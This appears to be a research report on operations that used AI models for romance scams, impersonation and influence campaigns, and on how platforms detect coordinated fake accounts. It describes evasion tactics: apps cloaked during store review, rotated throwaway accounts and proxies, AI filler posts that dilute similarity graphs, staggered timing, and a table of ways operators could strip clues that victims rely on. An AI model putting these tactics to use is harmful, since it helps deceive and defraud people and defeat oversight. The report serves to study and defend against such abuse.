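Anthropic does not say what first exposed the network. Kurir's *Mračna strana ljubavi u doba veštačke inteligencije*, an article on a Serbian news site, reports that a fairly new prepaid account began sending more than 100,000 requests a day, but gives no source. NDTV's *Dating App Scams Use Gig Workers, AI Chatbots To Deceive Thousands* also mentions one account with an unusually large number of requests.

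The figure is plausible. If each request produced one message, that account would have carried more than half of the network's average daily traffic. But a popular new app could produce the same jump, so the volume would only have justified further investigation. According to Kurir, investigators then found similar code and servers behind different apps, internal documents in Chinese, and a distinctive, recurring writing style.

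The studio's accounts were also suspicious because it bought access through Chinese resellers, rotated among throwaway accounts and sent its traffic through a proxy in the United States. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch accounts tied to such reseller networks. A provider can therefore cut off part of an operation like this without knowing that it involves dating.

#### What the app stores could see

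Dating sites ordinarily have staff who look for fake profiles, but here the company had created the fake profiles itself, so nobody was looking for them. Apple and Google were better placed to notice because their stores distributed the apps, but the studio had prepared for their reviews. It built an interface component that became active only while a store was reviewing the app. It also gave parts of the code different names in each app to defeat checks for near-copies, and it could hide the link to outside payment processors during a review.

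Some connections between the apps were still visible despite these precautions. Digital Trends' *Looking for love?* reports that the security researcher Matthew Gore-Kormanik examined the apps at The Verge's request and found that several supposedly separate ones shared code and servers. CNA found that the Google Play listings for Kira and Nalo named the same company, at a virtual office in South Dakota.

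Anthropic shared its findings with Apple and Google, which removed most of the apps from their stores. But Digital Trends reports that several stayed available for months after Anthropic discovered the network. Kira was still on Google Play on September 17, a week after Anthropic published the case. Banning the studio's accounts cut off its access to Claude, but people could still download an app that might run on another model.

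#### What the targets could see

Two men who had used Romi told CNA how they became suspicious. One of them, Max Aurel, a logistics worker in Chicago, received a video call from a real woman within a minute of signing up. From then on, replies came about 30 seconds after he wrote, at any hour, and profiles he had never chosen messaged him first. He deleted the app after half a day.

The other man, a construction worker in Texas who used the name Aurelio Calix, found the conversations about music, jobs and children personal and convincing. He then sent every match the same request for a date or a video call. They all gave the same answer, that they should stay on the app. He canceled a week after subscribing. CNA could not verify which of the men's chats were with AI.

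Calix's test worked because he was talking to several matches at once. One woman might have refused out of caution, but caution could not easily explain the same refusal from all of them. An operator who uses many personas on one target lets that target compare their responses.

Gore-Kormanik caught a different mistake. NDTV reports that a match called "Jennifer" video-called him, showed only a moving curtain, and later complimented his voice, although his microphone had been off.

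The studio's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, while each user knew only about his own suspicions. Anthropic doesn't say what the studio did with this information, but the studio could have used it to decide who should get a call from a real worker.

### The cloned activist

The group that Anthropic calls GTG-84006 seems to have talked to far fewer people, but it impersonated someone they already knew. Anthropic linked it to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group, and to the MEK's political front. The operators shared an AI agent called "Viktor", which ran on Claude. They had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist to copy his style, and told it in Persian that it was now the activist. It then held live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently suspected nothing.

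The operators collected information as well as spreading a message. They gathered material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They also analyzed 51,944 archived messages from the conversations to compile dossiers on dozens of people.

Even if those messages involved 100 people, they would average more than 500 a person, over five times the maximum average on the dating apps. The two counts may not be comparable, since the archive could include both sides of each chat or cover a longer period. Still, the difference suggests that the group put much more effort into each relationship.

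#### What the provider could see

An instruction to write as a named, real person is stronger evidence of deception than a companion-app prompt. But it isn't conclusive, because a busy activist might ask an assistant to answer his messages in his voice. Anthropic could rule out that explanation because it could see how the group worked.

Each workspace on the agent platform had its own long-term memory files. The operators filled these with lists of banned words, approved sources, rules for managing accounts and ways to avoid detection. One operator loaded the MEK's founding doctrine for others to reuse. The operators also referred to the MEK's leadership, sent work to a committee for approval and repeatedly wrote "per our contract".

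These files let the agent keep producing material without a person directing each session. Anthropic thinks the work was likely centrally directed but could not verify how much control the leadership had.

#### What Telegram and the contacts could see

Telegram could have noticed an account that copied a real man's, or that the impersonation accounts sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once. Two contacts who knew each other could have discovered that they had both received the headline, but it might not have seemed odd, because friends often forward the same news to several people.

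The activist could have uncovered the scheme if a friend had mentioned a conversation that the activist knew he had never had. Impersonated people and companies sometimes do warn others. Scammers in a separate operation run from Cambodia posed as law firms and real American attorneys, and at least one of the impersonated firms issued a public warning, according to OpenAI. But the activist's contacts inside Iran may have had good reason not to discuss their political conversations with anyone.

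### "Date Bait"

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and a developer whose software used its models. Together they ran a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, which OpenAI named "Date Bait". People and software took turns in the conversation:

1. The scammers bought social media ads for a fictitious dating and escort service, "Klub Romantis", and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.
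2. A chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist asked each man what type of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram with a tracking link and a promotional code.
3. On Telegram, human scammers using ChatGPT and automated replies made the conversation more romantic and sexual. They steered him to fake dating platforms called "LoveCode" and "SexAction".
4. A "mentor" used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete "missions", each more expensive than the last.
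5. The scammers invented a final fee to collect one larger payment, which they called the "kill". When he had paid as much as he could, they blocked him.

The scammers' own messages suggested that they handled hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either figure.

#### Status reports on the victims

The later messages in this scam demanded money, which made them more incriminating than anything a dating-app persona wrote. The scammers' office work was even more incriminating. They had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his estimated "kill" value in rupiah. One user who asked for tax advice gave "scammer" as an occupation. The scammers also had ChatGPT translate messages between the supervisors, who spoke Chinese, and the workers, who spoke Indonesian. They tracked the performance of departments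 such as "Lead Generation" and "Reception Team".

A single status report could cover many victims, so investigators could learn more about the size of the scam from it than from individual chats. It also identified people who had lost money. The amounts are less trustworthy because the "kill" values were only the scammers' guesses at how much more they could extract.

#### What the platforms and the men could see

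The social network that carried the ads could have seen who paid for them, whom they targeted and where the links led. OpenAI thinks the targeted ads were a key driver of engagement, so removing them early might have done more than blocking any one conversation. Telegram could have noticed accounts that repeatedly exchanged many messages with a stranger and then blocked him.

The men could see the fees growing, but the scammers had anticipated that they might wonder how other customers were doing. The fake platform showed a feed of AI-written announcements congratulating invented clients on completing missions and winning prizes, so a man who looked there would have found only success stories.

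### What gave the operations away

The three operations differed greatly in size and in how much of the talking they left to AI, but in each case records covering many conversations revealed more than any single conversation did.

| | Dating apps | Cloned activist | "Date Bait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People involved | At least 25,000 in two weeks | One man's contacts; dossiers on dozens of people | Hundreds at a time, by the scammers' account |
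| Who wrote the messages | Mostly Claude | A shared agent running on Claude | A chatbot, then people using ChatGPT and automated replies |
| What one exchange looked like | A companion-app chat | A political discussion with a friend | Flirting, and later demands for money |
| What wider records revealed | A common system prompt, related apps and accounts | Shared instructions, committee approvals, links to the MEK | Lists of victims, staff and expected payments |
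| What a target might notice | Instant replies; identical refusals | A friend with the same headline; a talk the activist didn't remember | Fees that kept rising |

An operator hides the purpose of a conversation from the target but has to describe the work clearly in instructions to an AI agent or reports to a supervisor. Anyone running hundreds of conversations also needs some way to keep them consistent and track their progress. When operators write these instructions, reports or records with the same AI model they use for the conversations, the provider can read them.

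Anthropic found a similar contrast in an operation that tried to recruit informants among people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The operator, who was aligned with the Chinese government, spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted the recruitment messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they came in. A provider might have mistaken those exchanges for ordinary translation. The aim was much clearer when the operator had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert and check whether the deceptive messages suited the targets' dialect and psychology.

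Shared account infrastructure was a less dependable clue. It helped connect the dating apps, but the people impersonating the activist shared none. A shared system prompt is also limited as evidence, because every honest app with many users gives its model the same instructions in each conversation. It becomes suspicious alongside other evidence, such as an advertisement promising that every profile is human.

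A more careful operator could keep victim lists in an ordinary spreadsheet, write instructions that resemble a companion app's, and use the provider's model only for the chats. The provider would then have little evidence beyond traffic and account details. The dating-app studio ran its conversations almost this way, but it also used Claude to build the apps. That may be how Anthropic saw developer documentation describing how the apps evaded store reviews.

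## How platforms find and remove networks of fake accounts

Platforms look for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) mainly by examining account activity, such as when accounts registered, which devices they use, how they pay for ads and whom they approach. Many of the documented cases come from Facebook and Instagram because Meta has reported publicly on this work since 2017.

### From registration to removal

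Screening begins when someone opens an account. In testimony recorded by openparliament.ca, a site that covers Canada's Parliament, Meta said it stopped millions of attempts to create fake accounts every day. It said it had disabled more than two billion fake accounts that year, over 99% of them before any user reported them. That percentage covers only the accounts Meta caught, so it doesn't show how many Meta missed.

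An account can look suspicious before it has done anything. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes more than 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts created in scripted bursts, mainly in Pakistan. The accounts posted little or nothing and had few connections, so Meta's usual classifiers had little behavior to analyze. But a program had apparently generated their Hindi names without following the patterns of the language, and one was about as pronounceable as "SSSSS KKKKK" would be in English. Registration data also set the accounts apart. Meta thinks the operator was storing them until they looked old enough to pass as genuine, probably for other scammers to use.

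Platforms can also link fake accounts through shared devices. In a second fraud case, Meta removed more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images to find targets, mostly in the United States, for a gift-card scam. The operators presented the accounts as being in many countries, but a disproportionate share of them ran on a small number of devices, and Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria. The operators also put coded strings in their posts, apparently to track how each batch performed.

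Payments can add to the evidence. The Russian network behind the fake International Burke Institute paid for its Facebook and Instagram ads mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales.

Investigators also compare what accounts do and when. CSO Online's *Meta outlines US involvement in social media disinformation in new report* describes a 2022 case in which accounts posing as locals in Iran, Central Asia and the Middle East posted mostly during US East Coast business hours. Meta connected some of the accounts to the US military. In 2026 a Russian network prepared Facebook Pages for Hungary months in advance by posting ordinary news, then renamed them all at the same time just before its campaign began.

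Any of these signs can be innocent, since families share computers and newsrooms react to the same events. Platforms and researchers therefore combine many small similarities in a graph, a network of points joined by lines. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes how this graph is usually built. Software first connects each account to the things it has done, such as sharing a link or using a hashtag. It then connects two accounts directly if they did many of the same things. The assumption is that genuine users differ somewhat in what they do, so a group whose members are all strongly connected to one another deserves attention.

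Human reviewers then must determine whether the group is deceptive, because fan clubs and political parties also coordinate. Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior applies regardless of what the accounts post or whether their operator is foreign or domestic. Once investigators conclude that a network is deceptive, Meta tries to remove all of it at once. According to Meta's *Security* page, piecemeal removal makes it easier for a group to come back. It would presumably also warn the operator while other accounts were still running.

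### A graph method with five accounts

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, describe a method for finding Telegram channels that push the same message in different words. A channel is a public feed that one publisher sends to many subscribers, but the calculation works the same way for ordinary accounts:

1. A language model turns every post into an embedding (a list of numbers), as Clio does with its summaries. The model they chose handles both English and Russian, so a post and its translation receive similar lists.
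2. Software compares posts from different accounts using cosine similarity. For two lists a and b, this is (a · b) / (|a| × |b|), where a · b multiplies the matching entries and adds the results, and |a| is the length of a as an arrow. Two posts match if their similarity is at least 0.85 and they appeared within six hours of each other.
3. The software counts the matching pairs of posts for accounts i and j, written c(i, j). It divides by the square root of the product of their numbers of original posts, n(i) and n(j), to get the weight of the edge: w(i, j) = c(i, j) / √(n(i) × n(j)).
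4. Each account's score is the sum of its five heaviest edges, and investigators start with the highest scores.

Suppose A, B and C belong to a campaign and write 16, 25 and 36 posts in a week, while D and E are honest newsrooms that write 400 and 625.

| Pair | Matching posts | √(n(i) × n(j)) | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 20 | 0.50 |
| A and C | 12 | 24 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 12 | 30 | 0.40 |
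| B and D | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |
| C and E | 3 | 150 | 0.02 |
| D and E | 50 | 500 | 0.10 |

The other four pairs have no matches. The newsrooms share far more posts than any other pair, because they cover the same events, and a simple count would put them at the top. After the division, A scores 1.00, B and C score 0.92 each, and D and E score only 0.12. If an investigator then kept only edges of at least 0.20, A, B and C would remain as a fully connected group and the newsrooms would drop out. (That cutoff is just for illustration. Antonakaki and Ioannidis rank the channels and set no fixed limit for edges.)

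The operator could hide the group by having a language model write harmless filler posts. If A, B and C each posted four times as much but kept the same number of matches, their edge weights would fall to 0.125, 0.125 and 0.10, and the campaign would look much like the two newsrooms.

### Lockstep detection and the size of a hidden campaign

Facebook was using graphs to find fake accounts before language models could hold a conversation. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for finding people who sold Page Likes. The method searched for lockstep behavior, in which a group of users likes the same set of Pages at about the same times. It used only the graph of users, Pages and the times of the Likes, and ignored what accounts wrote.

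*ORFEL* (2015) restates the definition with four settings: a minimum number of users, a minimum number of Pages, a time window for each Page, and the share of the pattern that must be present. The last setting lets the detector catch a group even if some members skip a Page. *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) explains that the method ignores Likes outside the suspicious pattern, so sellers can't escape detection by having their accounts like other things as well. It also notes that choosing the minimum attack size is difficult.

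Those minimums limit how much an operator can do without being noticed. Suppose a detector flags any 21 accounts that like the same three Pages within the time window, and an operator with 1,000 accounts wants to promote ten Pages. At most 20 accounts can like all three Pages in any set of three without being flagged. Ten Pages contain 120 such sets, so the operator can use at most 20 × 120 = 2,400 combinations of one account and one set.

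An account that likes three Pages uses one combination of three, but an account that likes four uses four. If all 1,000 accounts like the same number of Pages, they can like no more than three each, so the operator gets at most 3,000 Likes instead of 10,000. The operator can start again after the window passes, so the detector limits the campaign's speed more than its total Likes.

*ORFEL* argues that small attacks are hard to detect but do little harm unless there are extremely many of them. This is reasonable for Likes, which are valuable only in bulk. It is much less reassuring for private manipulation, because one conversation can cost a person their savings and an operator with a language model can run a great many small campaigns.

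Some sellers of Likes learned to spread them over longer periods and mix in Likes for popular Pages, which made their accounts harder to find by clustering. *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* (2015) tested a similar clustering method on 3,670 users from six "like farms", businesses that sell Likes, and on 1,408 ordinary users. The method had trouble finding the farms that used these tactics. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) reports that a classifier trained on the accounts' posts could detect these farms with high accuracy. Operators can now make that classifier less effective by using language models to fill each timeline with varied and plausible posts.

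#### A more general limit

In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) calculate when a coordinated group becomes detectable at all. For each pair of accounts, they estimate a p-value, the probability that two independent accounts would act at least as close together in time as these two did. They convert the p-value into a score, −log(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent pairs. The average score of coordinated pairs, μ, measures how strongly the group is synchronized.

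If a population of n accounts contains one coordinated group of k accounts, tests that a computer can run quickly begin to pick up the group when μ exceeds the smaller of these two values:

- √n / (k − 1)
- √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1))

A μ of 0.5 is a faint signal, since a typical coordinated pair would have a p-value of 0.35, compared with 0.50 for an independent pair. Even so, among 10,000 accounts, the group reaches the limit at about 170. If the operator halves the signal by making the accounts behave more independently, the limit rises to about 240. At these sizes, the operator has to cut the signal to a quarter to hide twice as many accounts.

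The formulas assume one uniform group and independent pairs, but real campaigns often consist of several teams. The results also depend on how much similarity the investigator expects by chance. Some tests adjust for each account's daily routine, while others adjust for everybody reacting to the same viral post. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) instead shuffles the connections between accounts and their activities to see how much similarity remains.

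Iannucci and colleagues checked their method on 26 known influence operations. They found unusually dense groups of accounts in almost every data set, but often these weren't the operations. When they combined seven kinds of activity, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts in the groups that one method returned belonged to the operation, depending on how they defined chance. That method did much better on some single activities, especially reposting. A platform that automatically banned every dense group would remove many innocent people.

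### When a language model writes the posts

To test detectors on AI-written campaigns, researchers need to know which accounts belong to a campaign, but on real platforms they rarely do. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore collected about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels on the conflicts involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, and inserted between 5 and 20 invented channels into copies of that data. Each invented channel had ten ordinary AI-written posts a day and up to four posts that pushed a fictional claim.

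The results below use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign channel gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| What the detector looks for | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the claim | 0.36–0.53 |
| Simultaneous posting | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
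| Similar wording | Claims with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A detector based on shared links also worked perfectly until the campaign stopped using a link. An operator with a language model can reword posts, stagger them and drop links with almost no effort. Comparing the meaning of posts is much harder to defeat, and it worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

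The AUC for quiet campaigns looks respectable, but a few genuine channels were even more alike than the campaign's channels. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would therefore have found at most one from the campaign. Catching 80% of one quiet campaign's channels would have meant flagging 16.6% of the genuine ones. The error rate also varied by political community. The detector flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and no Israeli ones, although some of these groups were small. Channels that relay the same sources were the most likely to look coordinated.

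Antonakaki and Ioannidis also ran campaigns in a simulation where AI wrote the posts of the genuine channels. Every detector failed because the simulated genuine channels were about 40 times more similar to one another than real channels are. This is partly a fault of the simulation, but campaigns could also become harder to detect on real platforms if more people write their ordinary posts with the same few models. Some simulated channels also repeated the campaign's claims after seeing them, and the detector mistook several of these channels for part of the campaign. A platform could make the same mistake with people a campaign has persuaded.

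Defenders can use language models too. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes systems that combine the connections in a graph with a language model's analysis of the text. One of them, FraudSquad, looks for AI-written spam reviews. Defenders can also watch for changes in how accounts behave. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) notes that coordinated accounts adjust their posting intervals and language to resemble genuine communities, and these adjustments might help reveal them.

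### What Meta found in 2026

Meta's August report mainly covers the first half of 2026. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every influence network in the report. Some operators used it only to make profile photos, while others automated much of their production of text, images and video. Meta says it still identified the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

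The most automated example was a commercial network run from Israel, apparently for several clients. Its operators posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists in countries including France, Angola, Iran and Australia. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts, four Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts and about 32,500 followed at least one Page, though the operators spent only around $100 on ads.

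The operators called their method "Mother-Child". Main accounts published the political message, and clusters of fake accounts posted comments that an outside company's AI model wrote to fit each post. The comments made the main accounts look popular so that more people would see them. Although the AI could vary every comment, the fake accounts still had to comment on the same main accounts' posts, which left a pattern in the graph of interactions between accounts. Meta found the network during a wider investigation of the region but doesn't explain which clue identified it.

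A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria had a similar weakness. It used language models to write original articles for invented local news sites, but its distribution was still conspicuous because one cluster of its accounts posted identical text within a very short time, much as accounts did before AI.

Other networks took more care. One Iranian network used separate devices for each of its media brands and kept accounts in reserve. A second used clean devices and proxies, which route traffic through another location, to reduce the technical links between its accounts. Meta caught both, which is better evidence that its methods work than catching careless networks.

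### Does behavioral detection still work?

Meta concludes from these cases that behavioral detection still works against influence operations that use AI. But like Anthropic's published cases, they include only detected networks. They show that operations using AI can be detected, but not what share of operations Meta catches.

Research data may have the same bias. Iannucci and colleagues found that their crudest timing tests were best at separating known operations from ordinary accounts, which suggests that the operations hardly tried to imitate normal timing. Platforms may never have caught the operations that did. The way researchers selected the ordinary accounts for comparison could also explain the result.

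Meta found some of the networks in the report by means other than their behavior. A tip from OpenAI led it to the Burke Institute network, and it discovered the Pakistani accounts through names and registration data. The report's fraud chapter also acknowledges that dormant accounts need methods other than behavioral detection.

Platforms evidently detected some networks too late to stop them from attracting an audience. A pro-Russian network run from France and Spain had about 184,200 accounts following its Pages, and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran had about 79,400 followers in total. Follower counts are a poor measure of influence, and some of the followers may be fake. Proto Thema's *Η Meta «ξήλωσε» ιρανικό δίκτυο προπαγάνδας που χρησιμοποιούσε AI* reports, citing Axios, that a Meta spokesperson called the Iranian network's engagement meaningful but limited.

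The planted Telegram campaigns are a fairer test because the researchers knew what there was to find. Their results support Meta's claim for loud campaigns but undermine it for quiet ones. However, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had only public messages. Meta can also examine devices, internet addresses and payments, so it could be considerably better at catching quiet campaigns than these results suggest. Meta could find out by letting independent testers plant harmless networks and publishing how many it caught.

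Meta expects defenders' advantage over attackers to shrink, calling it "real but not permanent". As of August, it had not seen attackers make extensive use of AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. But AI was already holding most of the conversations on the fake dating apps, where Meta could not detect it.

### Private messages, encrypted services and an operator's own app

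Graph methods connect fake accounts that post the same links, promote the same Page or reply to the same post. In a private campaign, one fake account can discuss music with one target while another discusses divorce with someone else. The two accounts have no link, Page or phrase in common, so graph methods don't connect them.

A platform may notice an account that contacts many strangers, replies at all hours or uses the same device as dozens of other accounts. It might also compare private messages, if it can read them. That would require searching all other users' conversations too, and AI-written messages to different people may not be similar enough to match.

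WhatsApp can't run such a search on its servers because end-to-end encryption lets only the participants' devices read the messages. It can use only account and traffic data and whatever users report. Users can also forward a suspicious message through WhatsApp or Messenger to Sago, a chatbot that the company Mythos Labs built on Meta's Llama model, and ask whether the message is likely to be a scam. But Meta receives no user data from Sago, so those messages don't reach its detectors.

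Many operators use a large platform only to make contact. Meta removed over 2,000 accounts, mainly from Ghana and Nigeria, that sent people to outside websites and messaging channels for fake investments and other frauds. The accounts' activity on Facebook and Instagram was mostly preparation, and Meta could not see the rest of the fraud. Meta found the accounts through email addresses supplied by the National Elder Fraud Coordination Center, an American group that helps investigate fraud against older people.

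Platforms can sometimes block the websites a scam relies on instead of detecting its messages. Scammers in Taiwan ran innocuous Pages about shopping deals and sent the fraudulent link only in private messages. Meta monitored newly registered web domains for imitations of convenience-store brands and blocked more than 10,000 domains, many before anyone had used them on its services. This works only if the scam needs a recognizable website, and a fake persona that manipulates its target through conversation may not need one.

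Public activity can also expose an account that sends private messages. The Iranian operators with 79,400 Instagram followers wrote privately to politicians and media outlets to propose working together, and Meta told Axios that none of these approaches succeeded, as Proto Thema reports. Their meme accounts were public, which gave investigators another way to find them that they wouldn't have with operators who send only private messages.

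An operator who moves to another service may also end up on one that searches less thoroughly for fake accounts. Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on takedowns, according to Antonakaki and Ioannidis. When the operator also runs the app, as with the dating-app studio, the platform is no longer an independent observer.

### What happened to Doppelganger

Doppelganger is a Russian influence operation that uses fake websites and advertising to reach people in Europe, the United States and elsewhere. Meta first reported it in 2022 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company. The US Justice Department also linked the operation's early infrastructure to ANO Dialog, an organization that Moscow's city government founded in 2019. Meta calls Doppelganger the most persistent Russian covert influence operation it tracks, so it is a good case for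 studying what repeated removal can achieve.

By late 2024, Doppelganger's activity on Meta's services had become crude. It ran large numbers of ads with a few words over an image and no link to an outside site. It developed no convincing personas and built no audience, and Meta's systems typically blocked the ads before anyone saw them. Without links, the ads couldn't bring readers to fake news sites, so the operation had lost much of its usefulness on Facebook.

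In January 2025, the American think tank FDD, citing research by Alliance4Europe, reported that Doppelganger had expanded to another platform, Bluesky. On Meta's services, its daily activity suddenly stopped in late January 2026. It resumed in March with ads aimed at Hungary before an election, and in late May it returned to targeting France and Germany. Meta does not explain the pause, so crediting enforcement for it would be a mistake.

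Meanwhile the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog were running smaller campaigns that looked quite different. Meta gives figures for three of them:

| Operator | Main targets | What Meta removed | Followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency | The EU and Ukraine | 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages, 4 Instagram accounts | About 1,300 for the Pages |
| ANO Dialog | Armenian voters and the diaspora | 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 13 Instagram accounts | About 9,600 for the Pages and 10,400 on Instagram |
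| ANO Dialog and a Russian PR firm | Moldova, the US, Ukraine and several African countries | 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 Groups, 14 Instagram accounts | About 8,000 for the Pages and 900 on Instagram |

The Armenian campaign promoted a pro-Russian billionaire's party before the June 2026 election. One of its likely AI-generated personas was "Ani", a 25-year-old who supposedly lived in both Berlin and Yerevan. The third campaign used a fictitious research institute to run surveys with leading questions, then advertised the answers as reliable statistics. In the United States, it promoted favorable articles about the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev while surveying Americans on whether they viewed him positively, presumably to see if the articles were improving their opinion of him.

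Meta argues that constant pressure degrades the quality of these operations and reduces their reach. The ads without links fit that argument, but the newer campaigns fit it less well. Meta describes their targeting as more flexible and their material as more varied, and they attracted followers, which the bulk advertising didn't, though their audiences were still small. Enforcement seems to have made the old method nearly useless on Meta's services and pushed the operators toward methods that take more work but may persuade more people.

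Meta also publishes threat indicators, such as the web domains an operation uses, so that other companies can block them and researchers can search for related activity. Similar methods and a shared contractor helped connect the new campaigns to Doppelganger. The Social Design Agency's offshoot sent readers through complex chains of redirects, as Doppelganger had in 2023 and 2024, and a recent ANO Dialog network had hired the same contractor as Doppelganger. Outsiders also contributed, including the Slovak think tank GLOBSEC, which had drawn attention to the fictitious research institute before Meta reported on it.

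A published list of domains is useful only while the operators keep using them, and Doppelganger constantly replaces its fake websites. The operators can also use the list to see which parts of their infrastructure they need to change, and they can still operate on platforms that don't act on it.

New networks also keep appearing from other countries. *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report* (Novruz, 2026) describes a network of 367 Facebook and 360 Instagram accounts that Meta reported in March. Meta's August report covers another Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan, with 15 Facebook and 96 Instagram accounts, but Meta does not connect the two.

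When fake accounts are used for fraud, police can sometimes arrest the people behind them. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an October operation against West African scam networks in which the company removed more than 3.7 million accounts, Pages and groups. Police arrested 28 people and rescued 117 whom traffickers had forced to work in the scams. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase identified more than 65 people who were being defrauded at the time. An earlier campaign against scam compounds in Southeast Asia had also led to arrests, but similar activity then surfaced in new countries. Arresting the staff of a Russian state-linked agency would be harder, because they work in a country whose government has little reason to stop them.

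## How targets discover the deception by comparing notes

When providers and platforms miss a private campaign, its targets may still uncover it by comparing the messages they received. They don't need to recognize AI writing to do this. Two women who learn that the same man has proposed to both of them can see that something is wrong, whether a person or an AI wrote the proposals.

Most of the detailed accounts involve human scammers, or operations where outsiders don't know how much of the writing AI did. AI could remove some of the clues that exposed these scams, but targets would probably face much the same difficulties, such as shame and isolation.

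### From suspicion to a report

Comparing notes stops a campaign only if somebody gets through several steps:

1. A target becomes suspicious. Attachment makes this harder, because the target wants the relationship to be real and the scammer has an excuse ready for each oddity.
2. The target looks for other people who know the same persona. Many are too ashamed to ask, and some have stopped talking to the friends who doubted the relationship.
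3. The target finds one. Other victims may live in another country, or may have told their stories only under false names.
4. They compare their accounts and notice a revealing match or conflict. The scammer can respond by telling each of them that the other is lying.
5. Somebody believes them. To a police officer or a customer-service agent, the story may sound like an ordinary failed romance.
6. They report it to someone able to act. A local police force can do little about a scammer abroad.

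If half of all targets got through each step, only one in 64 would get through all six.

Whether matching messages reveal deception depends on the kind of deception. In a romance scam, they are incriminating, because a sincere suitor wouldn't send the same declaration of love to two people. In political manipulation, they may mean nothing, since an honest activist tells everyone the same thing. Contradictory messages are more revealing there, for example if one persona poses as a conservative with some people and a socialist with others.

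People may also refuse to act on good evidence. Ally Armeson of FightCybercrime.org, who has worked with 880 victims, compares their situation to a prison in a desert, where they can see the bars but the emptiness outside looks worse (quoted in Linderman, 2026, *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’*).

### Five clues

Targets have exposed false personas through several kinds of inconsistency. An operator who uses AI could remove most of them.

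| Clue | How a target finds it | How an operator could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph under two names | Searching the web for the image | Generate a new face for each target |
| One name with two life stories | Talking to someone else who knows the persona | Give the AI a record of everything the persona has said |
| One script told to many people | Putting messages side by side | Have the AI write each message afresh |
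| One account whose public history contradicts itself | Reading the account's old posts | Use accounts with no public posts |
| One payment route | Following the money to a name or address | Use a separate route for each target |

The payment route is probably the hardest to vary, because somebody has to open each account or find a person to receive the money. But an operator who wants to change political opinions may never ask for money, so many of the campaigns this report covers would lack this clue.

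When an operator reuses a persona, targets who don't know each other have something in common to search for. If the operator invents a new persona for each target, two targets could meet, talk about their online boyfriends and never suspect a connection, because one describes an engineer called Paul and the other a widower called Marco. To see the connection, they would have to notice that both men gave the same excuse for avoiding video calls or wanted money sent to the same account.

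Hearing the same excuse is weak evidence that targets are dealing with the same operator, because unrelated scammers use the same excuses. It can still help them recognize a familiar type of scam. A shared account is much more direct evidence of a single operator.

Human scammers have a practical reason to reuse personas, because somebody has to write each one and remember it. AI makes new personas easy to create, but operators may still reuse them. The dating-app network Anthropic found had more than five targets for every persona.

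### Women who paid to write to models

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) collected several such discoveries in a 2026 investigation of the Social Discovery Group, whose owner controls more than 60 dating brands. Its sites charge some members for almost every message and are free for others. According to ICIJ, models' photographs and prerecorded videos appeared on free profiles that kept paying members writing.

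| Woman | How she found out | How long it lasted | What she spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria, Cyprus | Searched for "Dan's" photograph and found a Brazilian model | About 20 months before she faced her doubts | $61,141, on three profiles |
| Silvia, Brazil | Another woman wrote to say that she had been dating the same man for two years | Four years | About $5,000 |
| Elizabeth, New York | "Enzo" approached two of her friends on the same site | Six years, by her account | About $50,000 |
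| Dana, South Carolina | Made a second profile, which "Patti" courted in the same way | Not stated | $25,000 to $30,000 |
| Melanie, Australia | Hired a private investigator | Seven months of payments | $136,000 |

Enzo told Elizabeth his cat was called Fernando, but told one of her friends it was called Coco. If several people took turns playing Enzo, one of them could easily have forgotten the cat's name. The Russian news outlet Verstka, cited by ICIJ, reported that staff at a company in Georgia could choose from up to 300 profiles at a time while chatting on the group's sites. An AI persona with a written memory would be less likely to get such details wrong.

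Dana's method is useful because it doesn't depend on finding another victim. Anyone can open a second account and see whether the persona declares its love on the same timeline. The test would work less well against an AI that adapted its approach to each new profile, though it would still show that the persona was courting two people at once.

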